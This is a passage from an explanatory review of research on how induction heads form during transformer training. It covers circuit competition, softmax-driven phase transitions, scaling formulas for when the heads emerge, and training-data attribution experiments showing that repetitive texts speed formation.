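of its previous size. With r = 10% and v = 20%, for example, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. Repeating the relevant pair several times in the same text has the opposite effect. With b copies of it among many irrelevant pairs, the gradient is about b times as large.

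Induction circuits can also compete with each other. A three-layer model with one head per layer can build one from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The starting weights determined which circuit won, but not always in an obvious way. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to benefit when a matching weight that belonged only to the circuit in layers 2 and 3 started out large. Musat and colleagues suspect that this weight strengthened the circuit in layers 2 and 3 just enough to suppress the one in layers 1 and 3.

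### Sudden change in a single part

In the toy model with three numbers, the sudden rise comes from interaction between parts. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue that the softmax can make a single part change abruptly on its own. They study a single attention layer that learns to output the token before each position. They call this layer a "copy head", but it does the job of a previous-token head.

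Their theory calculates which attention pattern is most probable, given some initial assumptions about the weights and a certain number of training sequences. It doesn't follow training step by step. The calculation reduces the pattern to a mixture of two simpler ones, uniform attention and attention to the previous token. With softmax attention, there are two candidate mixtures, one almost uniform and one concentrated on the previous token. In the main example, the most probable mixture jumps from the first to the second at about 300 training sequences. Without a softmax, attention to the previous token increases gradually with the number of sequences.

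Trained networks matched these predictions closely. However, the jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, not as a single model trains for longer. A model trained on slightly more data can end up with a very different attention pattern, which is related to sudden formation during training but isn't the same thing. The theory also covers only the first layer of the induction circuit.

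*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) extends the question of how circuits form to in-context meta-learning, a more complicated kind of learning from context. In this setting, circuits emerge in several phases.

### Predicting the timing on natural text

The evidence for clamping, associative memories, competition between circuits and jumps with dataset size comes from synthetic tasks. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of passages the model reads before each weight update, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each passage. They dated the emergence of induction heads to the point where the highest prefix-matching score began to rise.

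The number of updates before this point was approximately

574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for a batch size of 16 and 780 for a batch size of 512. Larger batches need fewer updates but much more text, about 407 million tokens instead of 46 million. Model size made no significant difference, even when Aoyama and colleagues included existing Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters.

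The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the number of tokens equals the number of updates times batch size times context size, and the researchers knew both sizes in advance. The result is still useful, and it held across three random seeds for six combinations of the two sizes.

Aoyama and colleagues kept B and C fixed and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated bigram. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but didn't significantly change when it began to rise. With too little repetition, induction heads didn't form.

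To find out how much is enough, they generated text from natural bigram frequencies and controlled two properties:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the same passage.
- Reliability is how often the token after the repeat is the same as before.

Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, but not with the two figures reversed, although both versions contain the same number of repeated bigrams. The approximate boundary is

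reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats need to be followed by the same token as before, compared with about 89% if only 1% of tokens are repeats.

In another experiment, on fully synthetic text, repetition alone wasn't enough. When each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, no head developed a high prefix-matching score, even when repetition had a frequency and reliability of 90%. These models did show some induction-like behaviour on other measures. Near the boundary, groups of similar tokens and word frequencies like those of natural language also helped induction heads form.

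Larger batches made induction heads appear after fewer updates, but the final model wasn't always better. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the final loss improved as the batch size increased to 64, then got worse at larger sizes.

### Training texts that speed up induction

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to identify the particular training texts that make induction heads form. They estimated the influence of a text z on a head as

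−∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the model's loss on the text z, and f measures how well the head does induction. The gradients ∇L(z) and ∇f are taken only with respect to that head's weights, and H describes the curvature of the loss as those weights change. The formula estimates how counting z more heavily in training would change the head, and how that change would affect f.

The most influential texts were highly repetitive. They included LaTeX and XML, computer code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total influence.

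To test these estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period when induction heads form. Removing the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads' emergence, while repeating those texts accelerated it. Removing or repeating random texts had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than the influence scores alone, and it comes from natural training data. The researchers also calculated influence scores for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them.

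These results are consistent with the finding that repetition changes how steep the rise is but not when it starts. Chen and colleagues changed the data while the heads were forming, when a steeper rise would look like faster formation.

No special group of texts triggered the sudden change. Influential texts were spread evenly through training, and those from earlier or later periods worked about as well as those from the period of rapid change. Induction scores still rose when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the texts during that period. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential texts. The researchers conclude that progress accumulates steadily until the circuit forms, and that repetitive texts make it form sooner.

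They also used a language model to describe the patterns in the most influential texts and write programs that generated more text with those patterns. Adding synthetic text based on the smallest model's patterns raised induction scores by about 10–16% in the four models by the end of the test period. In the 160-million-parameter model, these patterns raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns from that model's own influential texts. The heads eventually reach similar scores anyway, so these gains mostly reflect faster formation. The researchers found no noticeable harm to general language modelling or factual recall.

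In-context learning, which Chen and colleagues measured with a variant of the token-loss difference, improved when the changes in training data sped up the formation of induction heads and got worse when they slowed it. This supports a causal connection, but repetitive texts could also improve the use of context in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Given Şahin and colleagues' results on this kind of measure, the experiment provides little evidence about learning new tasks from examples.
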